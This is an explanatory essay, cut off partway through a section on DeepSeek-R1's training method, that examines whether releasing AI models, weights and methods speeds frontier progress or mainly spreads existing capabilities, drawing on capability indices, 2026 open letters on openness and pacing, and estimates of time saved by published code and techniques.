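# Does open-source AI speed up or slow down progress toward advanced AI?

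## What can be opened, and what "faster" means

Open-source AI is the practice of publishing AI models, or the code, data and methods behind them, so that outsiders can use, study and change them. Meta, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI have all done this in some form. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. People argue about open release on many grounds, including misuse, who should control the technology, and how release affects the speed of AI progress. A common view is that powerful AI will arrive sooner if everyone can build on everyone else's work, so people who release models must want AI to go faster, and people who want it to go slower must oppose release. Critics reply that giving models away can reduce the profits that pay for research, or that it changes who has AI much more than it changes how good the best AI is.

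The argument has reached governments. In the summer of 2026, the US administration considered new scrutiny of Chinese open models, which were close behind the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than twenty other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions", according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The dispute is hard to judge partly because "open" and "faster" can each mean several things.

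### What a developer can open

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program combines input text with the weights through a long series of multiplications to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, which is slow and expensive. Whoever has the weights therefore has the usable result of that spending. They can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor it or switch it off. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that users can remove the developer's safeguards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

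A model's weights don't show how it was made. To make it again, an outsider needs the training code, which is the software and settings used to adjust the weights, and the training data, which is the text the model learned from. The code lets someone repeat the procedure or change a step. With the data, they can check whether the answers to a test were in the training text, or trace a false belief to its source in that text. A developer can also publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training, which let researchers see when a behaviour appeared without paying to train the model themselves.

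Researchers can publish methods without releasing a model. The transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, reached the rest of the field as a research paper. Open science means publishing methods, data, results and failures so that others can check them and build on them. Failures are published least often. When Meta released its OPT models in 2022, it also published the logbook of the training run, which *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still lists among the key resources for research.

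Two models show how much "open" releases can differ. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means the weights are public but the training data and code may stay private. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of which are used for any given piece of text. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so running the model requires a server full of expensive AI chips. The licence also requires a company that sells access to K3 to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million, and Lambert insists that a licence with such terms is not open source.

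Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is a fully open model, meaning that its weights, training data and training code are all public. It comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the smaller one runs on a good home computer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports details that companies usually keep secret, including how much text each chip processed per second. The checkpoints are public as well. For *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a study of how models respond to different varieties of a language, the researchers downloaded the 7-billion-parameter model at four stages without needing permission: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and the finished model. Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, served a similar purpose earlier, offering models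 in different sizes for studying what changes as models grow.

The strongest models that people can download are typically not the ones whose development they can study. K3, for example, has almost ninety times as many parameters as the larger Olmo 3. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls this "open distribution" and says it isn't the same as an open model. He objects that outsiders with only the weights can't study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions. They can only guess from how the finished model behaves.

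There are many positions in between. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Before any of these models existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees. He listed source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and the organisation's goals, and suggested that a lab could even put always-on webcams in its meeting rooms. His list does not include weights, which most people now argue about, and that is a reason not to treat the current argument as the whole subject. Openness about safety techniques looked good to him on almost any view, but he thought openness about source code and science might tighten a race between developers.

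A rougher classification is more useful for judging a single release. *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean*, a 2024 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, uses three terms from William Isaac of Google DeepMind. Disclosure is how much the developer reveals about how the model was made. Accessibility is how easily people can work with it, given their tools and hardware. Availability is whether they can get it at all. When xAI released the 314 billion parameters of its Grok model with no real documentation, the model did well only on availability, whereas Olmo and Pythia do well on nearly everything. The difference matters for speed because a rival laboratory that wants to build something better learns most from disclosure, while a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers mainly needs accessibility and availability.

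### Three meanings of "faster"

"Open source makes AI go faster" can mean that the frontier (the most capable AI in existence) reaches a given level of ability sooner, that other developers catch up with the frontier sooner, or that more people use a given ability sooner. The first is faster AI progress in the strict sense, while the other two are faster diffusion, the spread of something that already exists.

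Bostrom combines these when he asks whether openness leads to faster "development and deployment", but his answer treats them separately. He argues that in the short term, opening existing work mostly spreads current techniques, and the effect is positive but small. Over a period long enough for new research, openness also changes how much companies invest and how much effort they duplicate, and he finds no general answer for that period.

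To see the difference in an actual case one needs a way to measure the frontier. Single tests don't last. Models tend to max them out within one to three years, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by stitching many tests together. The index assigns each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the model's score on the test as

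score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from every score it has, which puts models on the same scale even if some were never run on the older tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

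These are some of the scores for 2026 in Epoch AI's data, rounded to one decimal place.

| Release date | Model | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | closed | 156.2 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 158.6 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | closed | 162.5 |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | open | 152.0 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | open | 157.3 |

The best score of any public model was 162.5 both before and after Kimi K3 came out, so the release itself did nothing in the first sense of "faster". It did a lot in the second sense, because K3 beat GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight release a month earlier, by five points and reached a level that closed models had passed between February and March. K3's lag in months is uncertain, since the margin of error on its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune harder for the tests,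 which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Once K3's weights were public, companies other than Moonshot could host it, and organisations that won't send their data to an outside supplier could run it themselves. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot's own price was no lower than those of its closed rivals. Open models as a group are nevertheless widely used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests along to many different models. Eight of its ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and DeepSeek overtook Google for the top spot in text requests on 3 August, by Mozilla's account. DeepSeek's best model then scored about 154, eight points below the frontier. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, so we can't infer much from these figures about ChatGPT's hundreds of millions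 of users. But they do show that a company's models can be heavily used without being the most capable.

K3 might still affect the frontier later. Researchers might learn something from it that helps them build a better model, or a competitor might work faster because of it. Either claim would need separate evidence of what people did after the release.

### How fast the frontier is moving

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. The change came with reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. In November 2026, Epoch reported a new record of 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is about six points above the trend line and at the upper edge of Epoch's forecast range for that week.

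The other widely used measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and fits a curve to the agent's success rate as the tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR reports a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and an agent usually finishes several times faster. By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, using newer and harder tasks, it estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that the doubling time was 3.6 months.

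The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so growth of 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. But both measures rely on tidy tasks that a computer can mark, which is a weakness. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and slower growth. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The measures are better for comparing the pace of progress from year to year than for working out which jobs AI can do.

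Both also mostly cover public models, and companies have stronger ones in-house. METR got access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the rate had not changed, apart from one jump.

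### Accelerationist aims and accelerationist effects

People use "accelerationist" both for someone who wants AI to develop faster and for an act that makes it develop faster, but either can occur without the other. A company can want the fastest possible progress and still publish nothing because it wants to beat its competitors. The Google researchers who published the transformer in 2017 were working on machine translation, and their paper sped up the whole field whether or not they wanted that.

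Aims are fairly easy to find out because people tend to announce them, but effects are much harder. A release is accelerationist in effect if the frontier reached some level earlier than it would have without the release, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An index can show that progress sped up after September 2024, but not how much of the speedup, if any, came from openness.

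The best-known accelerationists by aim are the supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a loose movement that began online around 2022. They want AI, and technology in general, to advance as fast as possible, and they see most attempts to slow it down as harmful. Many of them favour open models, which is one reason outsiders treat the two causes as the same. Interconnects shows that the two can be separate, although it describes e/acc from a critic's side. Its author builds open models and thinks that getting AI sooner is probably better than getting it later, but wants no part of the movement.

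## The claim that openness and pace are separate questions

One defence of open release is that openness and speed are different subjects, so a view about one doesn't commit anyone to a view about the other. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Openness is about who gets access to something that people have already made.
2. Pace is about when people first make something more capable.
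3. Someone can hold any view about access together with any view about pace.
4. So open release is not inherently accelerationist.

People who make this argument often call the two questions orthogonal, meaning that the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

Calling openness and pace "orthogonal" could mean three things. They might be independent in meaning, so that calling a project open doesn't imply that it is fast. They might be independent as attitudes, so that a person can want one without wanting the other. Or they might be independent in effect, so that opening a model doesn't change when the next advance comes.

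Independence in effect doesn't follow from the other two kinds. The definition of smoking doesn't mention cancer, and plenty of people want to smoke without getting cancer, but smoking still causes cancer. Researchers had to find that out by studying smokers. Whether open release brings advanced AI closer is the same kind of question, and none of the three premises contains information about causes. The conclusion follows if "not inherently accelerationist" means that release doesn't speed up AI by definition, but not if it means that release doesn't speed up AI in fact.

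### Three imaginary laboratories

A laboratory could publish everything it has, including its failed experiments, and never buy more computing power. Its models may still improve as its researchers find ways to get more out of the same chips, but we couldn't infer how quickly from its publishing policy. The Allen Institute for AI is a rough real example, since it publishes nearly everything about its models, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

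A secret government project with unlimited money could train stronger and stronger models and show them to nobody. It would be completely closed, yet it might be moving the frontier faster than anyone else, provided the frontier includes unreleased systems. If we counted only public models, the project would count as making no progress, and any company could appear to slow down AI by hiding its work. METR's estimate that progress inside Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed shows why counting only public models would be a mistake.

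A laboratory that releases only two-year-old weights is harder to classify as open or closed. At the frontier's recent pace on Epoch AI's index, its releases would be about 28 points behind the frontier. They would spread existing abilities, while the laboratory might be training its newest model as fast as it could.

So openness and pace are easy to define separately, and I doubt that many critics of open release would deny it. But each of these laboratories could affect the frontier by changing what others do. A richer competitor could run the first one's published methods on a hundred times as many chips. News of the secret project could push another government into a race. And free two-year-old weights could take customers away from companies that need the money to train their next model.

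### Who wants which combination

If attitudes toward openness and pace are independent, there should be people or proposals for all four combinations: open and fast, open and slow, closed and fast, and closed and slow.

Supporters of e/acc are the obvious example of people who want AI development to be both open and fast. The investor Marc Andreessen, a hero of the movement, makes much the same case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, makes a more commercial case. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion". Huang also has a financial interest in open models, since people who download them need chips to run them.

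But most reasons for supporting open AI have little to do with speed. Interconnects divides the supporters into four camps:

- **Accelerationists and capitalists** think that getting AI as fast as possible is best for humanity, or expect to make money from open models, or both. Meta is in this camp because free models weaken its competitors, while its own income comes from advertising.
- **Scientists** want outsiders to be able to study AI, including its risks. Lambert puts himself here, along with the Allen Institute.
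- **Opponents of concentrated power** don't want a few companies to control the technology. They also want it to work for people whom those companies neglect, such as speakers of less common languages.
- **Freedom advocates** think that people should be able to own the technology they use. This was a central idea of the free software movement, and Lambert was surprised by how hard some of its veterans pressed it at a meeting on open AI at Columbia University.

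An organisation can belong to several camps at once, as Hugging Face does. Only the first camp has speed as a main reason for its position, and even a company in that camp, such as Meta, might support open models purely for business reasons.

Lambert objects to the extreme views and the behaviour of some e/acc leaders, and Andreessen's manifesto lists much of what Lambert works for among its "enemies". But he would still rather have faster AI than a slowdown or a pause. His position therefore shows that someone can support open models for reasons other than speed, but it doesn't show that a supporter of open models can want AI to slow down.

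Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, suggested a way to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, in a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 June. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would have to agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", and no single company could use its lead to pull further ahead.

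The frontier could still move under this plan. The leading laboratory could keep working with its older models. A competitor could also use the top model to build a better one, though it would then become the leader and lose the right to use its own model for research. But the company best placed to advance the frontier would have to do without its best tool, which would probably slow progress. The plan also requires only access, which a company can grant through a paid service without publishing any weights.

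Howard added that he doesn't want a slowdown himself and would rather open up self-improvement as widely as possible. He argued that a leading laboratory that says it wants to slow down should start with itself. His proposal is still both open and slow, as is Jake Gold's proposal for compulsory open weights.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for AI development that is both closed and fast. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he urges the United States to reach superintelligence before China does and to guard its laboratories' weights and methods as national secrets. He also expected open models to fall behind. According to a passage quoted in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, an essay about forecasts that leave out open models, nearly all progress in methods was happening inside the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing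 it. Kimi K3 suggests that he was too pessimistic about open models. But his position is coherent, because someone who thinks they are in a race has reason both to move fast and to keep their methods from competitors.

The last combination is closed and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they also propose making it illegal to publish research that makes AI more powerful or efficient.

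Such people are less typical of AI safety than many supporters of open models assume. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, and that he knows of none that has made opposing them its main work. A few have proposed policies that are incompatible with open weights, but they present this as collateral damage. Alexander is close to this community and neutral himself, so he is well placed to know, though he says his knowledge of the groups may be out of date.

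All four combinations therefore exist, at least as proposals, but they may not be equally common, because people's views on openness depend partly on the effects they expect it to have. Two people who both want slower AI can disagree about open release solely because they expect different effects. One may believe that it speeds up AI, which is a reason to oppose it, even if other considerations outweigh that reason. The other may believe that it drains money from the leading laboratories, which is a reason to support it.

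### Two letters in July 2026

In July 2026, the AI industry issued two open letters within five days asking the US government for help, one on openness and the other on pace. This was close to a natural test of whether attitudes toward the two go together.

The first was the letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, dated 24 July. Its signatories, which are companies and organisations, ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, according to the text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They also defend distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Most of their reasons concern getting AI used more widely, including in factories, hospitals and on farms. They also say that American leadership won't depend on a single frontier model.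 They expect competition to spur innovation, which might speed up frontier progress, but they take no position on whether governments should ever slow that progress down.

Employees of AI companies, signing as individuals, published the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and they ask the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The full text, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't mention open weights. The signatories want governments to have the option of slowing development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

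Press accounts of who signed differ, mainly because both lists kept growing. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) gives 25 companies for the openness letter on the first day and about fifty a few days later, while Krikorian gives 35. OpenAI had signed but Google had not when TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) appeared, and Google signed later. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 organisations on 2 August, including Amazon, which Il Foglio had listed as staying out. Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. The pacing letter grew from 1,134 signatures on its first day to 1,324 by 2 August.

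The lists show who was on which side. The table combines Microsoft's August list, the company statements that Zvi quotes, and a copy of the pacing signatures from 28 July that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

| Company | Openness letter | Pacing letter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | signed | endorsed it; 330 employees signed |
| Anthropic | did not sign | endorsed it; 533 employees signed |
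| Google | signed | 191 employees signed |
| Meta | signed | 62 employees signed |

OpenAI and Anthropic formally endorsed the pacing letter, although Tim Scott (2026), writing for Truthout, says the companies themselves didn't. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to work on the tools for doing so with other laboratories and "the open-source community". So OpenAI officially backed both letters, and it saw a role for open-source developers in pacing.

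Employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and EleutherAI also signed the pacing letter, while their employers signed the openness letter. This is weaker evidence, because an employee doesn't speak for a company. Even at OpenAI, only about 3% of the staff had signed by the evening of the first day. Employees can also disagree with their company's leaders. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom".

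Scott writes that the two letters concern different levels of the industry, which I think is closer to the truth than The Next Web's description of them as "opposite instincts". The openness letter is mainly about how widely people can use and adapt AI, and the pacing letter is about how quickly a few companies advance the most capable systems. A government could fund open models for hospitals and also prepare to limit automated AI research. Scott doesn't find this reassuring, since he expects the result to be AI everywhere, with the best systems still owned by a few.

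Some signers of the pacing letter drew the same distinction. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that if rules cover only public models, companies may move their most advanced work into private systems, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier". Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines complained that many slowdown proposals would put a few people in control of AI. He signed because he wants a way to coordinate progress that doesn't let one actor own the future. Drago doesn't mention open weights, but his view is close to that of Lambert's third camp, and he also supports being able to slow down.

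OpenAI's double signature shows that a large company can publicly back both causes without contradicting itself, but not that OpenAI wants AI to be open and slow. The company mostly sells closed models, so it gives up little by defending other people's right to publish weights. Supporting tools for a possible future slowdown is also easier than slowing down. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as trying to be on both sides of the divide, which could reflect conviction, lobbying or some of each.

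Anthropic did not sign the openness letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the pacing letter and later wrote essays on how to pace the frontier. But Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Those measures could affect developers of open models more than Anthropic, since the weights of a model that fails a test can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Even so, wanting a general rule about dangerous models is different from wanting to end open release.

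The two causes could also conflict in practice. Il Foglio points out that a slowdown would reach data centres and models that companies run on their own servers, but not models that thousands of people have already downloaded. Governments could still limit huge new training runs, so this gap matters less if progress depends on them. It matters more if downloaded models become good enough to do AI research on their own, which is the kind of progress the pacing letter is about.

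### What if release speeds things up anyway?

Someone who worries about speed can accept that openness and pace are defined differently, and that many supporters of open models don't care about speed, and still object to open release. Suppose a developer publishes a model because it wants hospitals to have good software, and a competitor uses what it learns from the model to reach the next level of capability six months early. The release has sped up progress, even though the developer only wanted to help hospitals. If releases generally have this effect, the definitions and the supporters' motives don't matter much.

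I think this objection is right about intentions. The orthogonality argument can show that people who support open models don't necessarily want to accelerate AI, but it can't rule out that releasing a model speeds up progress. Some supporters of open models even claim a large effect. In his October 2026 lecture at Harvard, Lambert credited openness with much of the AI revolution so far.

But the objection also needs evidence that releases speed up the frontier, and by how much. People disagreed about this in *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The original poster doubted that Meta's Llama or xAI's Grok had brought artificial general intelligence any closer, because their weights revealed no important new insight into how to build or train a model. Others replied that outsiders had made many advances on top of Stable Diffusion, an image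 model with public weights, including better ways to control the pictures and to fine-tune the model cheaply. The original poster answered that the comparable work on language models had probably added almost nothing to the frontier, and that people would have made the useful advances in AI agents anyway, using closed models.

The most useful evidence that an open release sped up the frontier would show that people developed a technique because of the release, that a leading laboratory used it in a better model, and roughly how long the laboratory would otherwise have taken to find it. If its own researchers were two weeks away from the same idea, the release saved them at most about two weeks. Internal records would help a great deal, but laboratories seldom publish them. Independent discoveries are a decent substitute. If several closed laboratories found a technique at about the same time,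 one open release probably didn't matter much.

A release might also speed up progress at the frontier by frightening competitors into spending more on research, even if nobody learned anything from the weights. Or it might slow progress by forcing them to cut their prices and then their research budgets. To tell which happened, one would compare companies' planned spending before the release with their actual spending afterwards, and look for other reasons their plans might have changed.

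Timing alone is much weaker evidence. The speedup since September 2024 began with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model was closed, so the timing is no reason to credit a release of weights. But the researchers who built o1 could draw on years of published work, and might have taken longer without it.

Releasing weights may also affect the pace of progress differently from publishing methods. Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected advanced AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could copy and improve, which would have let anyone become a frontier laboratory. In practice, training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so he thinks that people with open weights can use a strong model but can't improve on the frontier. A well-funded competitor might be able to, because it has plenty of chips and may learn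 something from the weights. But his claim is roughly true of most people who download a model, so it makes sense to look first at what the few companies with enough computing power do after a release.

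## How openness can speed progress

Openness helps several kinds of work, only some of which improve the most advanced AI. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, distinguish three kinds of progress. Integration progress means finding new uses for a model and building it into products, such as a chatbot tutor in a language-learning app. Safety progress means learning why models behave badly and how to prevent it. Capability progress means building systems more powerful than any before them. They judge that releasing a model helps integration most, because anyone can adapt the model to their own needs. It helps capability less, because few people outside the leading laboratories have the chips, data and staff to train something better.

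Seger and colleagues think openness has some effect on capability. Outsiders may discover techniques that the leading laboratories then adopt, and people who learn by working with open models may later join those laboratories. But the paper dates from 2023, when most open developers had much less money than the leaders. Now the developer may be DeepSeek or Moonshot, and every well-funded competitor can read what it publishes. Integration and capability also overlap. A coding agent built on an existing model counts as integration, but if it helps AI researchers work faster, the next model arrives sooner.

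### Published methods

Openness speeds progress most directly when developers publish their methods, because a company with plenty of chips can use a method without needing the publisher's model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Amodei calls such methods compute multipliers. A method with a multiplier of 2 produces an equally good model for half the training cost. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Companies use these gains to train better models while spending at least as much as before.

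His figures can be turned into a rough estimate of time. He guesses that such improvements cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by a factor of four each year. A technique with multiplier m is then worth

t = ln(m) / ln(4) years

of ordinary improvement in efficiency, which is six months for a multiplier of 2 and about seven weeks for 1.2. That is roughly the most a competitor could gain directly from reading about the technique. It gains less if it was about to find the technique anyway, and nothing if it already uses it.

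Followers usually have more to learn from a published method than leaders do. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek succeeded by building new ideas on other people's published work, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. OpenAI's explanation was that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Both could be partly right, but distillation requires only access to a model's answers, so OpenAI could be vulnerable to it without publishing any weights.

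Publishing also helps a laboratory hire. Bostrom points out that talented young researchers want to show what they can do, so they prefer employers that let them publish. But if the laboratory only hires people who would otherwise have worked for a competitor, progress toward advanced AI may not speed up.

### Less duplicated work

When companies keep their methods secret, several may pay to discover the same thing. Suppose four leading laboratories have each found a different technique with a multiplier of 1.2, and the techniques work well together. If all four published, each would gain the other three techniques, for a combined multiplier of 1.2³, or about 1.7. That is worth nearly five months by the formula above. If they had all found the same technique, publishing it now would gain them nothing, although earlier publication would have freed three research teams to work on something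 else.

This example works only if all four publish. If only one does, its competitors gain a multiplier of 1.2 and it gains nothing. Bostrom nevertheless thinks that one developer choosing to be open is more likely to speed up progress than a rule requiring everyone to be open, because the rule could weaken companies' incentives to invest. He assumes that the open developer would otherwise have spent the lost profits on something unrelated to technology. If it would have spent them on research, its openness is less likely to speed up progress.

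In 2022, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how much time earlier publication had saved, or would have saved, groups following the leading developers. He studied how other groups had built models like GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in 2020 without publishing its weights or training code. These models included GPT-NeoX-20B, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, and Meta's OPT-175B.

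| Published material | Model | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (hypothetical) | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large enough datasets and the code to process them (hypothetical) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings (actual) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

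These estimates are informed guesses. For the code, Cottier looked at how long each team had worked and judged how much of that work OpenAI's code would have replaced. EleutherAI started its code repository in December 2020 and released the model in February 2022, while Meta's logbook covers about 11 weeks.

He also estimated what the published settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step, would save someone replicating GPT-3. A researcher with experience of large models told him that finding good settings takes perhaps 10% of a project's computing budget. His own first guess was 35%. He averaged the two, counting the researcher's figure three times as heavily, and got about 16%. He then halved that because other published settings would have helped anyway. His final estimate was 8% (with an interval from 1% to 20%), or about $440,000.

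In Cottier's estimate, Meta gained less from the code because it had more engineers, with more experience, who could write good training software themselves. Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked on the project far less than full-time, so the same number of hours took them more months. The savings were similar as a share of each project: two months out of 14 (14%) for EleutherAI and two weeks out of 11 (18%) for Meta. This comparison is rough because Meta's logbook may not cover all of its preparation, but it suggests that Meta saved less time largely because its whole project was shorter.

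The companies ahead of Meta would have gained even less because they already had their own private code. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing such code after a delay would bring forward their next models by no more than a month, unless the code contained a major efficiency improvement new even to them. His estimates are about people who wrote most of their code by hand, so they don't apply directly to teams with today's coding agents. But the reason for the difference, that code is most useful to people who can't easily write it themselves, should still hold.

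### Weights as a base for experiments

Releasing weights lets people experiment on a model that they couldn't afford to train. This was the main point of dispute in the LessWrong discussion of Llama and Grok. Someone responded to the argument that those weights revealed no important new insight by pointing out that weights inevitably reveal a model's architecture, because nobody can run the model without it. But this only helps competitors if the architecture contains something they don't know.

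Those who thought that releases speed up progress relied heavily on the example of Stable Diffusion. It wasn't the best image generator, but because its weights were public, people built ControlNet, which lets users set details such as a figure's pose, and found ways to merge models and keep a character consistent across images. One participant argued that when a technology becomes a cheap standard part, many people normally build on it and their improvements add up. He saw the same thing starting to happen with language models, which people were merging and finding new ways to connect to tools.

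Another participant described a view that existing models may already be close to general intelligence and lack only the right scaffolding, meaning software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. If so, such experiments would matter a great deal, and freely available weights would let far more people look for the right scaffolding.

The original poster replied that the useful work on agents would have happened through paid interfaces anyway. This argument is convincing for most scaffolding, which only requires sending text to a model and reading its output. Auto-GPT, one of the first popular AI agents, ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-4 in 2023. Access to weights matters more for techniques that change the model itself, like ControlNet. It also lets people run as many experiments as their hardware allows, without paying a supplier for each one.

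Cottier expected the effect to be small for language models. He guessed that the public release of OPT and BLOOM, two open models the size of GPT-3, would bring forward performance gains on particular tasks by half a month, with an uncertainty range of zero to two months. He expected no significant effect on the basic abilities that come from training on more text with more chips. The half-month estimate is small partly because researchers could already do much of the same work through OpenAI's interface.

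One example from the discussion is wrong. A participant had heard that Stable Diffusion led to LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune models. But Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the technique at Microsoft a year before Stable Diffusion came out, and they designed it for language models. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

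W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is very small. In the largest GPT-3, d and k are often both 12,288. With r = 4, the correction to such a table contains 98,304 numbers, compared with about 151 million in the table itself. Microsoft's researchers cut the file they had to save for each fine-tuned version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

According to Synced (2023), the independent researcher Simo Ryu later had the idea of using LoRA on Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face's *Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models (LoRA)* credits him with trying it first. So Stable Diffusion gave LoRA a new use and many new users but didn't produce it. Seger and colleagues mistakenly credit LoRA to open-source communities and describe it as training a small model on a stronger model's outputs, which is distillation.

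Open weights did play a part in LoRA's development, though. Microsoft's researchers tested the method on RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which all have public weights, before trying it on GPT-3, whose weights aren't public. Even people with access to a leading closed model found smaller open ones useful for experiments. This supports the general argument better than the Stable Diffusion story does, but it is hard to say how much time the open models saved, because DeBERTa was Microsoft's own and the company could have trained other small models.

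### What happened after DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first public reasoning model, o1-preview. DeepSeek published a paper explaining its method, along with the weights of R1, an experimental version called R1-Zero, and several smaller models trained on R1's answers. R1 is the best modern case for studying what openness does because the model was strong, the published method was important, and other developers reacted to it publicly.

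The recipe for R1-Zero is fairly simple. Researchers start with an ordinary language model and give it questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in the settings that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives. A program rewards correct answers, and also rewards the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, then compares each reward r with the others in the group:

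A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

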